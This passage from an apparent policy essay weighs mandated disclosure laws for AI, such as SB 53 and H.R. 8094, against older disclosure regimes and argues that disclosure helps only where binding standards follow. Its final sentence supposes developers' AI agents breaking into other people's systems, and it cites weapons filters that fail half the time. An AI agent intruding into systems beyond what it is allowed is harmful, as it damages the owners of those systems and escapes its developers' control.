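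The older cases support the letter's main point better than its own examples do. In Los Angeles and Massachusetts, the published figures measured compliance with standards that were already binding. Los Angeles restaurants had to follow a health code, and inspectors could close a dangerous kitchen regardless of the grade card in its window. Massachusetts water suppliers had to keep contaminants below legal limits. New York's hiring law, by contrast, required employers to publish an impact ratio but allowed them to keep using a tool with a bad one. Similarly, under SB 53 and H.R. 8094, a developer could truthfully report that its weapons filter fails half the time and keep selling the model without breaching the disclosure duties in either.

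There is much less evidence that disclosure laws prevent stricter ones. Illinois combined disclosure rules much like California's and New York's with compulsory audits, and California was considering changes to its AI safety laws before SB 53 was a year old. The coalition also based much of its case for standards on published incidents. A weak federal law could still block stronger rules if Congress adopted it in exchange for overriding state laws, a trade the letter warned against.

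Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, advise policymakers to work out which problems need a serious regulatory response and what would help. For AI, the answer differs by problem. Regulators cannot sensibly set a maximum failure rate for weapons filters until developers measure failures in the same way, so a disclosure rule would be a useful first step. But they do not need years of comparable data before requiring developers to warn the owners of systems that the developers' AI agents have broken into.
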